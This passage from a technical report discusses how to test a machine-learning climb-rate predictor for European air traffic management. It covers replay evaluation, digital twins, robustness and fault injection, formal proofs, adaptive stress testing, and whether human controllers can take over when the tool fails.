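EASA calls these reductions significant improvements but gives neither a unit nor a formula. The figures appear to measure the gap between predicted and actual traffic. They may be sums of errors over many flights, which would explain why the values for the February day, before the pandemic cut traffic, are almost twice those for the other two days. They are not errors in feet per minute, and a 5% reduction does not mean 5% less delay or risk.

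The training data ended on 30 September 2020, so the engineers had probably trained the network on most of the February and August flights they later used to test it. Only the December day was new, and it had the smallest gain. The network may have partly memorised the earlier days, but winter weather or a different mix of flights could also explain the smaller gain, and one day is too little data to separate these causes. December 2020 was also a quiet month. Controllers have less reason to interrupt a climb in light traffic, so the replay gives little evidence of how the network would perform on a busy summer day.

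The December result is still encouraging, since the network did better than BADA on flights it could not have seen. A convincing test would replay perhaps 50 days of traffic recorded after the training period, including busy days, and report the results by aircraft type. Krastev's requirements already call for an evaluation with real flight plans before the predictor enters operation.

### Simulated traffic and the UK digital twin

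Another limit of a replay is that the recorded aircraft do not react. If a new forecast would have led a flow manager to hold ten flights on the ground, the recording still shows them taking off. Engineers need a simulation to see what would have happened next, and they then have to verify the simulation too.

The most detailed plan for doing so comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project has built a *digital twin* of UK airspace, a computer model that uses real traffic data and can predict how that traffic will develop. The twin is mainly for training and testing AI systems that act as air traffic controllers. A learned model of aircraft performance produces a range of possible trajectories for each flight.

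*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper et al., 2026) distinguishes two properties that the twin needs. *Accuracy* is how closely it matches recorded data, by a stated measure and threshold. *Fidelity* is how realistically it represents the airspace, which depends on whether it includes everything relevant in enough detail and whether its aircraft do only what is physically possible. For example, a twin that leaves out the wind could reproduce every recorded flight accurately and still lack fidelity.

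Keane and colleagues organise the evidence as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that starts from one main claim, in this case that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. They divide this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence, and record their assumptions and the reasons for each choice. For example, a test on 1,000 recorded flights might support a claim that the predicted climbs are realistic. If the twin predicts a range for each flight that should contain the real climb rate 90% of the time, about 900 of the flights should fall within their ranges. The test also needs to limit the width of the ranges, because a range of 0 to 10,000 feet a minute would contain every flight's climb rate but be useless.

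The team does not yet claim that the twin meets these standards. Its assurance case lists the evidence still to be produced, and leaves out safety because the twin is a research tool. The twin covers the airspace above 19,500 feet controlled from the London area centre, but models the airspace below only in simplified form, and London's arrivals and departures do much of their climbing and descending there. It would therefore be poorly suited to testing either of EUROCONTROL's tools today, but other simulators could use the same method.

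### Testing robustness

The tests so far use inputs that are normal and correct. In 2024, EASA described the climb-rate predictor's robustness as still "to be investigated". EASA treats robustness separately from *stability*, which means that small changes to normal inputs cause only small changes in the output. A full set of tests for an air traffic model might look like this:

| Disturbance | How to test it | Acceptable result |
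|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add errors like those of the real sensors | The output changes only slightly |
| Missing field | Remove each field in turn | An error code, or a switch to the fallback |
| Unknown aircraft type or airport | Retrain without it, then test on its flights | An error no larger than the fallback's, or a rejection |
| Satellite-navigation interference | Shift, freeze or delete recorded positions | The component rejects the data or uses another source |
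| Hostile input | Search for the small change that alters the output most | No small change causes a dangerous error |
| Poisoned training data | Add false records and retrain | The data checks find them, or they have little effect |

The noise added in a robustness test has to resemble real measurement errors. Suppose each measurement of a climb rate is off by about 100 feet a minute. Averaging five measurements reduces the typical error to about 45 feet a minute if the errors are independent, but does not reduce it at all if all five are off by the same amount. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that one aircraft's estimates of the direction to another have persistent errors like this. A test that adds independent random errors to these estimates would make a system that relies on them look more robust than it is.

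Noise can badly degrade a model that takes images, as it did in the landing tests by Dario and colleagues. For speech recognition in air traffic control, the MLEAP team aimed for at most 10% of words wrong in all its test conditions, which included background noise, fast speech, and French and Chinese accents. The climb-rate predictor is less exposed to noise because none of its ten inputs is a live measurement. Its inputs are more likely to be missing, out of date or unknown.

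The effect of an unknown value depends on which of the network's inputs it belongs to. The network receives an airport as a latitude and longitude, so it will produce a normal-looking climb rate for an airport it has never seen, based on others nearby. That estimate may be good for a second airport in the same city but poor for one in a mountain valley. Aircraft types, airlines and registrations have no such natural position. The software converts each to a number, and a new one has no number until somebody assigns it. New registrations are by far the most common case, because airlines often take delivery of new aircraft of familiar types.

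Engineers can measure the network's errors on new aircraft types before any new type appears. They remove every flight by one existing type from the training data, retrain the network and test it on the removed flights. Repeating this for 20 types would show how large the errors usually are and which types are hardest to predict from the others. The same method works for airports and airlines.

**Satellite-navigation interference** matters more for a tool that uses live positions. Many aircraft work out their position from satellites and broadcast it, so jamming can remove the position and false signals can shift it. Collision avoidance systems have a good defence because, according to Katz and colleagues, they must query the other aircraft's transponder by radio to check a broadcast position before using it. For the climb-rate predictor, interference could corrupt the recorded flights used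 for training. The recorded altitude should be unaffected, since aircraft measure it by air pressure, but the climb could be recorded in the wrong place.

Hostile inputs are easiest to create when a model has many inputs. An attacker who knows the model can calculate how to change each input so that the effects add up, whereas random errors partly cancel out. If *n* inputs have equal influence and each changes by the same small amount, the deliberate change has about √n times the effect of a typical random one. That is a factor of 1,000 for an image with a million pixels, but only about three for a model with ten inputs. An attacker also cannot change some inputs, such as an airport's location. A more realistic risk is that an airline learns which flight plans produce a favourable forecast and files those to avoid delays.

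**Poisoned training data** are false records that an attacker plants to make the model learn something wrong. In the security assessment that EASA reproduces, EUROCONTROL considers this risk mitigated because the training system has no connection to the internet and its data come from a controlled source. These measures protect the stored records but do not show that they were correct when they arrived. An attacker would have to falsify a very large number of flights to change the predictions for a common aircraft type, but far fewer for a rare type with 3,700 samples. An accidental error, such as a software update that records climb rates in the wrong unit, seems more likely than an attack. The same retraining test would show whether the data checks can find such an error.

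All these tests examine the model by itself. To check whether the service continues when the model crashes or returns a wrong value, engineers deliberately cause faults in the complete system.

### What formal proof can show

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, not just those that someone has tested. Researchers often study such proofs using neural networks for collision avoidance. ACAS X, a family of collision-warning systems, bases its advice on calculations that weigh the possible movements of both aircraft. The drone version, ACAS Xu, looks up its advice in large tables, and developers have trained neural networks to replace these tables. According to EASA, the MLEAP version divides the possible situations among 45 models and must produce an output every second.

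Engineers can check such a network at every entry in the original table, because the table gives the expected answer. They cannot check every situation between the entries this way, but a proof can cover those situations by showing, for example, that the network advises a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead, within one mile and approaching.

One way to prove this uses the fact that, in many networks, each neuron follows one simple rule for positive values and another for negative ones. For any one combination of rules, the whole network is a linear formula, and a program called a solver can check the statement exactly. The solver has to cover every combination. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. EUROCONTROL's network, with 1,728 neurons in its hidden layers, has up to about 10⁵²⁰. Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them,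 but the work still grows very quickly as networks get larger.

A faster method, *abstract interpretation*, calculates a range for each neuron instead of an exact value. The ranges always contain the true values but may be too wide. If two neurons both equal an input between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but calculating it from their ranges alone gives −1 to 1. The method may therefore fail to prove a true statement. Engineers can get tighter results by dividing each input's range into smaller pieces, but ten pieces per input makes 100,000 combinations to check for five inputs and ten billion for ten.

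For these reasons, Belkacem and colleagues found that most of the properties engineers can currently verify are local, meaning they hold only near one particular input. Proofs over the whole input range are possible in some cases with few inputs. For the climb-rate predictor, a local proof might show that if BADA's rate for one flight changes by up to 50 feet a minute, the prediction changes by no more than 100. This would help against forecasts that flicker when repeatedly recalculated, but the proof would have to be repeated for other flights.

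A proof also needs a precise definition of the correct output. The table provides one for collision avoidance, but no formula gives the correct climb rate of an aircraft whose weight is unknown. A solver therefore could not prove that a prediction of 2,500 feet a minute is wrong for an aircraft that will climb at 1,500. It could prove that the predictor never exceeds 6,000 feet a minute, but a one-line check in Curtain can guarantee that too.

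## Testing that the service survives a failing model

EASA states that EUROCONTROL's verification of the climb-rate predictor covered system resilience as well as accuracy, but it reports no results from a resilience test. Its evidence of resilience is the design, in which the older calculation takes over if the model reaches its limits.

This describes what the engineers meant to build. To show that the finished system behaves this way, they would have to test what the argument assumes:

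- Curtain notices that the model has failed.
- Curtain is still running and can switch to BADA.
- BADA returns correct rates, and can do so for all the traffic at once.
- The resulting trajectories are accurate and early enough for the people and systems that use them.
- Engineers can bring the model back without causing another disturbance.

EUROCONTROL's security assessment concludes that an outage would have no operational impact, but it covers only the system that trains the model, so it does not show whether the service survives a failing model. The UK failure of 2023 shows the risk of assuming, without a test, that a backup will work. A test with one flight plan that stopped the primary system would have revealed that the backup stopped too.

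### Forcing the failures

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault in a running system and recording what happens. The climb-rate predictor suits this method because Curtain calls it through a fixed set of C functions, so testers can write a stand-in library with the same functions. The stand-in normally passes each request to the real library, but on command it can withhold, delay or change the prediction. Curtain needs no modification, so the test runs the same Curtain code that will go into service.

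| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The stand-in never returns | Curtain stops waiting and uses BADA |
| Late answer | Each reply takes 50 milliseconds, then five seconds | Curtain keeps to its time limit and no queue builds up |
| Crash | The stand-in reads from an invalid memory address | The process restarts on BADA and other flights are unaffected |
| Implausible value | The stand-in returns −500 or 9,000 feet a minute for a climb | Curtain rejects the value and uses BADA |
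| Plausible but wrong value | The stand-in adds 1,000 feet a minute for one flight in 1,000 | Position reports reveal the error within a stated time |
| Biased group | The stand-in adds 1,000 feet a minute for every flight by one aircraft type | Software or staff notice the pattern and withdraw the model for that type |

The published design would probably fail three of these tests. A crash in the library stops the process that Curtain runs in, and Krastev's requirements include no comparison with position reports that would expose a plausible error or a biased group. The tests are still worth running, because nobody knows how large the damage would be. For example, EASA says that a failure of the profiler process brings down the flow management system, but also that several copies of the process share the flights. If there were 35 copies, the crash of one might affect only its share of about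 860 flights, or it might affect all 30,000.

A full test could go like this:

1. Before starting, write down the level of service that must survive and how long the service may stay below it.
2. Replay a recorded day of traffic without any fault, then replay it with BADA alone.
3. Replay the same day again and inject a fault at a chosen moment.
4. Record when software or staff detect the fault, when BADA takes over, and which trajectories are late, missing or wrong.
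5. Remove the fault, return to the model, and continue until the output matches that of the run without a fault.
6. Repeat the test with different flights and at different moments, then at peak load, and finally with BADA serving all the traffic from the start.

Testers know which predictions they altered, so they can count the silent errors, which monitoring in operation cannot do.

Testers should test the return to the model as thoroughly as the switch away from it. Engineers can replace a faulty predictor with a repaired one while the library is running, but EASA notes that creating a predictor involves moving several lookup tables in memory. Doing this at a busy time could delay predictions. If a flight's data crashes the process, testers should also leave that data in the message queue to see whether the restarted process reads it and crashes again.

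All this has to run on a copy of the Network Manager's system, which may behave differently from the original. Developers of collision avoidance systems have the same problem with simulations. Katz and colleagues report that the team behind ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. The Network Manager could similarly switch the model off in the operational system on a quiet night and compare the switching time with that of the copy.

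### Measuring the loss and the recovery

Four numbers cover most of what a tester needs to report: the share of faults detected, the time to detect them, the depth of the performance loss and the time to recover. Suppose the Network Manager needs 3,500 trajectories a second and the predictor stops responding. Software detects this after ten seconds and switches to BADA, by which time 35,000 trajectories are waiting.

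If Curtain can now calculate 4,200 trajectories a second, it handles the 3,500 new requests arriving each second and clears 700 from the backlog, emptying the queue in another 50 seconds. The time to detect is ten seconds, the output fell by 100%, and the time to recover is one minute. If Curtain can manage only 3,600 a second, clearing the queue takes almost six minutes. Below 3,500, it never catches up, even though the switch worked.

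"Recovery" can mean that the fallback has taken over or that the model is back in use. For the climb-rate predictor, switching to the fallback might take a minute, but returning the model to use might take a week because engineers have to retrain it. A requirement that limits recovery time has to specify which meaning applies.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), who worked on AI for power grids, measure resilience by how a system recovers from a disruption. The area between normal performance and the actual curve combines the depth and duration of a loss:

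loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

Here Q(t) is the quality of the service at time *t*, with 1 for normal and 0 for no service. A total outage of one minute gives a loss of one minute. If the predictor is wrong about 2% of flights for six weeks without anyone noticing, the loss is 0.02 × 60,480 minutes, or about 20 hours, which is about 1,200 times the loss from the outage.

That comparison is useful because silent errors don't attract attention the way outages do. But it treats a missing trajectory and an inaccurate one as equally bad. A minute without any trajectories at a peak hour could disrupt more flights than a few slightly wrong forecasts. Testers should therefore report the lowest point next to the area. They should also keep separate curves for timeliness and accuracy, because biased trajectories for a group of flights still arrive on time and don't change the timeliness curve.

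*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which covers agents such as robots, defines *recovery cost* as the extra work after a disruption, relative to the work that remained when it began. For example, one version of Curtain might retry the model three times before it uses BADA, while another switches after the first failure. Both may recover within a minute, but the first sends four times as many requests to a model that is already failing.

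Where one measures also matters. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) suggests judging a whole system by the outcome of its mission, and lists failing gracefully and recovering from faults among the measures for a learned component. For the climb-rate predictor, those two measures should be applied to the trajectories instead. The component can return an error code, but Curtain has to do the recovering, so only the trajectories show whether it did.

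### Counting the errors that get through

The effect of a 95% detection rate depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the check rejects good predictions. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 predictions are wrong, and the check catches 95% of the wrong ones and rejects 0.5% of the good ones, it misses 50 wrong predictions and rejects 4,995 good ones.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
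| Wrong predictions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Good predictions | 994,005 | 4,995 | 999,000 |
| Total | 994,055 | 5,945 | 1,000,000 |

The check leaves 50 silent errors and sends 5,945 predictions to the fallback. About 84% of those fallbacks replace a good prediction, which loses little accuracy when the fallback is BADA. But an alarm for every fallback would be useless, because most would be false. A better alarm would be triggered by a change in the usual fallback rate of 0.59%. If the model went badly wrong on a group that makes up 1% of flights, the rate would rise to about 1.6% if the check caught all of it, but would stay the same if the check missed the group.

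At one prediction for each of the 300 million daily trajectories, the same percentages give 15,000 silent errors a day. The Network Manager recalculates each flight about 10,000 times, so these errors could all belong to two flights, or they could affect half of the day's flights once each. Testers should count the affected flights as well as the errors.

The 95% detection rate also needs evidence, and the calculation is the same as for the coverage functions. To show with 95% confidence that the check catches at least 95% of faults, the tester needs 59 injected faults, all caught, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 5%. If the check misses one, the tester needs 93 faults in total, with no other miss. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 faults, all caught.

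The 59 faults have to be separate trials. Conventional software usually responds the same way to the same fault in the same state, so repeating an identical negative climb rate 59 times is close to running a single trial. Testers have to vary the flight, the timing, the load and the size of the error.

The result also holds only for the kinds of fault that the testers injected, in the proportions they chose. If they inject ten faults of each of the six kinds in the earlier table and the system catches all 60, the result supports a 95% catch rate for that mixture. For any single kind, ten out of ten shows only that the rate is at least 74%. Showing 95% for each kind takes 6 × 59 = 354 faults. Even then, the result does not cover a seventh kind, such as a library that overwrites Curtain's memory.

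### Load tests and an unexplained number

The required 100 requests a second is far below the average of about 3,470 trajectories a second. The difference could arise because many copies of the component share the load or because most trajectories need no new prediction. The second explanation is unlikely, because the same requirement says that Curtain must send a request whenever it needs to build or update a trajectory.

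The true load may be even higher. The model takes an altitude band as an input, so a complete climb needs a prediction for each band it crosses. If a climb crosses ten bands, 3,470 trajectories a second need about 35,000 predictions a second, not counting descents. A single request might cover all the bands, but EASA does not define a request. Its "rough estimation" of 300 million trajectories a day also doesn't separate live operations from simulations.

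Without these details and the number of copies, engineers cannot set a realistic load for a test. A test at 100 requests a second would satisfy the requirement as written, but if the component had only one copy, that would be less than 3% of the average load it had to handle. With 35 copies, the total capacity would be 3,500 requests a second, less than 1% above the average load. Traffic varies over the day, and in an hour with twice the average load, about 12 million requests would pile up.

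Krastev's requirements include load tests during development and verification. A useful test would start from the load in the busiest minute on record, add a margin for growth, and run for several days to reveal slow memory leaks. The testers would then remove one copy of the profiler process. Since a fixed rule assigns each flight to one copy, they need to check whether the remaining copies take over its flights or those flights stop receiving updates.

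The test with BADA serving all the traffic is worth running even though BADA did this for years and its rate is already an input to the model. The old system did not also have to handle thousands of failed predictions a second. Suppose that Curtain writes a 200-byte line to a log for each failure. At 3,500 failures a second, that is 60 gigabytes a day, on a disk that Curtain shares with other critical processes. The disk could fill and stop the service on the second day, even if the fallback worked for the first ten minutes.

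### Searching for failures that nobody listed

A table of faults contains only faults that somebody thought of. Random simulation can find other faults, but slowly. Katz and colleagues point out that if the probability of a near collision is one in a billion per encounter, engineers have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability reliably.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning program to search for failures instead. The program chooses disturbances in a simulation, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and receives a reward that depends on the result. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) defines the reward as follows:

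- a fixed amount, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −*d* if the run ends without one, where *d* measures how far the system was from failing;
- log *p* for each earlier step, where *p* is the probability of the disturbance at that step.

The middle term guides the program towards a failure before it has found any. For the climb-rate predictor, a failure might be a sector count that is wrong by ten aircraft without an alarm. A run that makes the count wrong by seven has a *d* of three, and scores better than one that makes it wrong by two. The last term makes the program prefer likely disturbances. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program searches for the most probable chain of events that ends in failure.

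Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied this method to software close to EUROCONTROL's case, the trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system still in development. The testing program chose waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A run counted as a failure if the predicted length of a turn did not match its angle and radius. They compared the method with routes from a navigation database, random simulation, and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts random sampling towards the inputs that came closest to a failure.

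| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The developers had been relying on the database routes, which revealed nothing. The 4,394 failures represent fewer faults, because once the program had found a weakness, it kept producing small variations of it. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In a more interesting case, two waypoints were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about three nautical miles past its intended end. Engineers have to group such results by cause before they can judge them. Because the program was trying to cause failures, the 88% of runs that failed does not indicate how often the predictor would fail in normal use. The predictor was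 also conventional deterministic software, so the experiment supports the search method but does not show how often learned models fail.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports a search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft with a prototype of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, which found near collisions in 18. The simulation started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, so this rate is a poor guide to normal flying. In one case, the system sensibly advised a simulated pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The pilot then climbed as advised, which was now wrong because the other aircraft was above.

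Switching to a fallback involves a similar delay. Testers of the climb-rate predictor should therefore let the search change the traffic after the system detects a fault and before it switches to BADA, for example by sending a burst of delayed flights.

A variant called *differential* adaptive stress testing runs two simulations side by side and looks for events that make one system fail but not the other. This suits a new tool with an older fallback. One simulation would contain the model with its checks, the other would contain BADA alone, and the search would look for traffic that BADA alone handled better. Because the search is designed to ignore failures that occur in both simulations, it misses common-cause failures, such as those caused by a wrong BADA value for an aircraft type. An ordinary search without the comparison is therefore also needed.

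The method is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it for ship systems whose inner workings testers cannot see. The method does not prove that a system is safe, because when a search finds no failure, as in the other 82 encounters, the program may have missed one.

### Results from simulated networks

Direct measurements of how learned systems recover from faults are rare in air traffic. AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has developed both measures of recovery and programs that cause the disturbances. In the project's power-grid experiment, Tjhay and colleagues tested learned agents that relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid. Their programs changed the data the agents received but not the grid, much as a faulty sensor would.

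Some disturbances imitated natural faults and others imitated attacks. The team measured robustness by the agents' stability and by the effect on their reward, the score they learn to maximise. A test programme for air traffic could copy this method, but results from a power grid would not carry over directly, because the grid agents choose actions and then see the consequences, while the climb-rate predictor only supplies a number to other software. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, from the same project, compared decisions in the three sectors and found that those in railways and air traffic were the most similar.

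CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. It describes the BlueSky air traffic simulator and programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks in each sector. It gives no recovery times or other resilience results for air traffic.

British researchers have tested AI agents that control simulated traffic, but the tests measured the agents' competence, not whether the service survives when an agent fails. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports how assessors graded two agents, one of them rule-based, against a framework used to train human controllers. In the first round, in January 2025, most grades were unsatisfactory. The aircraft stayed separated throughout, but the assessors recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure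 separation. An agent at this level would need a fallback even when nothing in the system had failed.

The simulator for such tests is fast enough for large-scale fault injection. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), it runs at about ten times real time for the whole area controlled from London and 50 times for a single sector. The 354 one-hour tests needed to cover six kinds of fault would take about a day and a half for the whole area, or about seven hours for one sector. They could show how traffic develops after a control agent stops working or starts giving bad instructions. Testing whether Curtain switches to BADA would instead require a copy of the Network Manager's own software.

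## Testing whether controllers can take over

Curtain can replace a missing climb rate with BADA's rate without involving a controller. A controller becomes the real fallback when software has nothing to substitute, as with the buffer marker in the arrival-spacing tool, or when no check has flagged a wrong output. Relying on the controller then involves four assumptions:

- The controller notices the failure.
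- There is still time to act.
- One person can handle the traffic without the tool.
- The controller has kept up the necessary skill.

Controllers can have very little time to take over. Suppose software that resolves conflicts stops working while two aircraft, 40 nautical miles apart, fly towards each other at 480 knots each. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they will reach the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles in 131 seconds. If the controller needs 40 seconds to understand the situation and choose a solution and 15 to give the instructions, and the aircraft need 30 to turn far enough, the controller has 46 seconds to notice that the software has stopped.

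A controller who has only been supervising the software may need longer. In their NASA literature review, *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, Edwards and Lee explain that a controller who is "out of the loop" first has to build a picture of the traffic, then find the problem and form a plan. If this takes 90 seconds instead of 40, the controller in the example will be too late even if they notice the failure immediately.

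These times have to be measured with controllers in a simulator, because the methods engineers use to analyse equipment failures cannot supply them. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues write in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis are unsuitable for human performance because they handle dependencies and changes over time poorly.

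### When the aid is wrong

In the best-known experiments, now more than twenty years old, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed the Free Flight concept, in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second it was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

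A single conflict cannot show how large the effect is in general. But if Metzger and Parasuraman had stopped after the first experiment, in which the aid always worked, they would have found only benefits. Such a trial can't show whether controllers will cope when the aid fails.

A 2025 experiment with 192 participants compared two kinds of automation in a simulated conflict-detection task. One kind highlighted conflicts and near misses, and participants resolved the conflicts themselves. The other resolved conflicts automatically. Each participant experienced one failure.

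| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution only | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, participants also noticed the failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than the baseline group. In the head-on example, the aircraft would get 6.3 miles closer to each other in that time, which is more than the required separation.

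The last row compares failures of two different tools, so the 42 points do not measure over-reliance alone. The third row is a fairer comparison because the resolution tool failed in both groups. Participants who also had highlighting were more likely to miss the failure than those who never had highlighting, apparently because they had come to depend on it to direct their attention. A second aid can therefore make a takeover worse if it fails together with the first, which could easily happen if both use the same wrong climb rate.

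### Traffic that only the tool makes possible

NASA has tested much more ambitious automation with controllers in simulators at its Ames Research Center. The conditions ranged from near-current practice to software that detected conflicts, issued solutions and alerted the controller only to exceptional cases. Overall performance was best with the most automation. Controllers rated that condition highly acceptable at twice the peak traffic of the time, though some aircraft still came closer together than the rules allow.

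Those results make a failure at that traffic level more worrying. Edwards and Lee call it a critical question whether a controller could safely handle by hand a number of aircraft that was possible only with automation. Suppose a controller can manage 15 aircraft unaided and the tool raises this to 30. If each aircraft spends ten minutes in the sector, about three leave every minute. Even if flow managers stop all new arrivals immediately when the tool fails, the controller has more than 15 aircraft for the next five minutes.

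In one definition of graceful degradation that Edwards and Lee review, the system must keep meeting its safety requirements until demand has fallen to a level that the degraded system can handle. This definition fits the example sector well, and it means that something other than the controller's unaided effort has to keep 30 aircraft apart for five minutes. A simpler conflict warning on separate equipment might do this, or the provider could limit the sector to 20 aircraft and accept a smaller benefit from the tool.

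A small experiment with eight retired controllers supports the concern. They worked at current and projected traffic levels, with and without automated help for routine tasks. In the heavier traffic, they reported a significantly higher workload, and their conflict detection got significantly worse only when they had no automated help. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline when they did have help. It also did not test how controllers respond to losing that help unexpectedly.

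Tools can also become useless without breaking. In interviews for *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, 12 retired controllers described how technical faults, weather and human limitations make each other worse. For instance, a tool that predicts aircraft positions along planned routes is of little help once thunderstorms force every pilot off those routes. The controller loses the tool just when the traffic becomes hardest to manage. A trial that injects faults only in calm weather would miss this combination.

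### Handing aircraft back

Software that controls aircraft has to return them to a human controller when it reaches its limits. The German Aerospace Center is developing such a digital controller. *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung* (Diedrich, 2026), a student research project, compared ways of returning aircraft to a human controller. Diedrich designed several versions for each of three situations: a conflict, the failure of part of the system, and a pilot's request for a different altitude. Experts ranked prototype displays and rated them on a questionnaire.

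Diedrich recommends handing over both aircraft in a conflict at the same time. If the software kept one, the controller and the software might each turn an aircraft without access to the other's plan. The experts also found a countdown helpful, but saw no advantage in letting the controller and the software share control of a single aircraft.

Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, used workshops with expert controllers to find which tasks they would accept delegating and when control should change hands. The findings are opinions about prototypes, since nobody in the workshops had to take over moving traffic. They can help in designing a handover, but they don't show whether controllers will complete one in time. A countdown to handover also requires software that can predict the handover. It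 suits a conflict that will become too complex in two minutes, but not a software crash, which happens without warning.

### What the 2026 agent tests measured

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, published in January 2026, describes British tests in which the humans in the loop were instructors who watched and graded the software. They did not share the traffic with it, and the tests did not measure tool failure or handover to a controller.

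The researchers adapted NATS's five-month basic course for trainee controllers. The course follows legal requirements set by the regulator. Each agent controlled traffic alone in three 30-minute simulations. Instructors graded each competency on a four-level scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and a certified assessor then decided whether the overall performance was satisfactory.

| Agent and test date | Passed | Failed |
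|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes by trial and improvement. Neither is a trained neural network, so the results are weak evidence of how learned controllers would perform.

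The researchers left out two of the course's six competencies, communication and human factors. For human trainees, the human factors competency includes resilience after mistakes.

The safety grade is still relevant to takeover because of how the course defines safety. Trainees must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and must also give instructions that keep them apart even if nobody gives another one. Suppose an agent has to climb one aircraft through the altitude of another. It could stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed, or let the climb continue and plan to turn one of them later. If the agent then stops working, the first instruction keeps the aircraft safe while a controller takes over, but the second leaves the controller with a conflict and no warning.

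Software that always gave instructions of the first kind would be much easier to replace in an emergency. Hawk did not yet do this in August 2025, although it had improved in the other three areas.

The grading method could also be used in takeover trials. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, and it was about the same for human and agent runs. That is enough to separate clearly good performances from clearly bad ones, but a trial should use several assessors rather than one.

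### How much to expect of controllers

People can deal with situations no designer foresaw, which is the main argument for keeping them as the fallback. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) concluded that people can clearly outperform automation on problems that demand creativity or knowledge from distant fields. A controller can ask a pilot what is wrong, get help from a colleague, or use empty airspace to keep aircraft apart. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, similarly stresses that controllers have tacit knowledge that technology cannot replicate.

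Controllers already work safely with imperfect tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that they learn where each tool is dependable and how to work around it where it is not. They learn this through daily use and by sharing experiences with colleagues on the same watch.

Controllers may find it harder to acquire this kind of knowledge about a learned model. A conventional tool usually fails in the same recognisable circumstances, but a model's errors may depend on a combination of airline, aircraft type and wind that a controller rarely sees. Retraining can also remove familiar errors and introduce new ones. Providers could help by telling controllers which traffic failed the coverage tests and what changed after each update.

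However, the National Research Council also lists extrapolating complex paths in space and time among the tasks that people do poorly, and finds that they are weak at monitoring for rare events. A controller whose trajectory predictor has failed silently needs to do both.

More reliable tools also give controllers less practice with failures. Suppose a tool visibly stops once every 2,000 hours at each working position, and a controller works there for 1,000 hours a year. The controller will experience about one failure every two years. If the tool were ten times more reliable, the controller would experience about one every 20 years, and many controllers would meet their first real failure after years of uninterrupted use.

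IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) predicts that controllers will lose skills where tools take over managing conflicts or making sense of the traffic. It criticises designs in which automation does the routine work and leaves people only the rare, complex cases. IFATCA represents controllers and so has an interest in keeping them central, but there is some independent evidence from medicine. Scientific American reports on specialists who began using an AI tool during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards.

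That is a fall of about a fifth within months. The two groups of examinations involved different patients, so the tool may not explain all of the fall. Unlike these specialists, controllers also have regular simulator training. Still, the result is a reason to measure controllers' unaided skill after a tool has been in use, rather than assume that a licence guarantees it.

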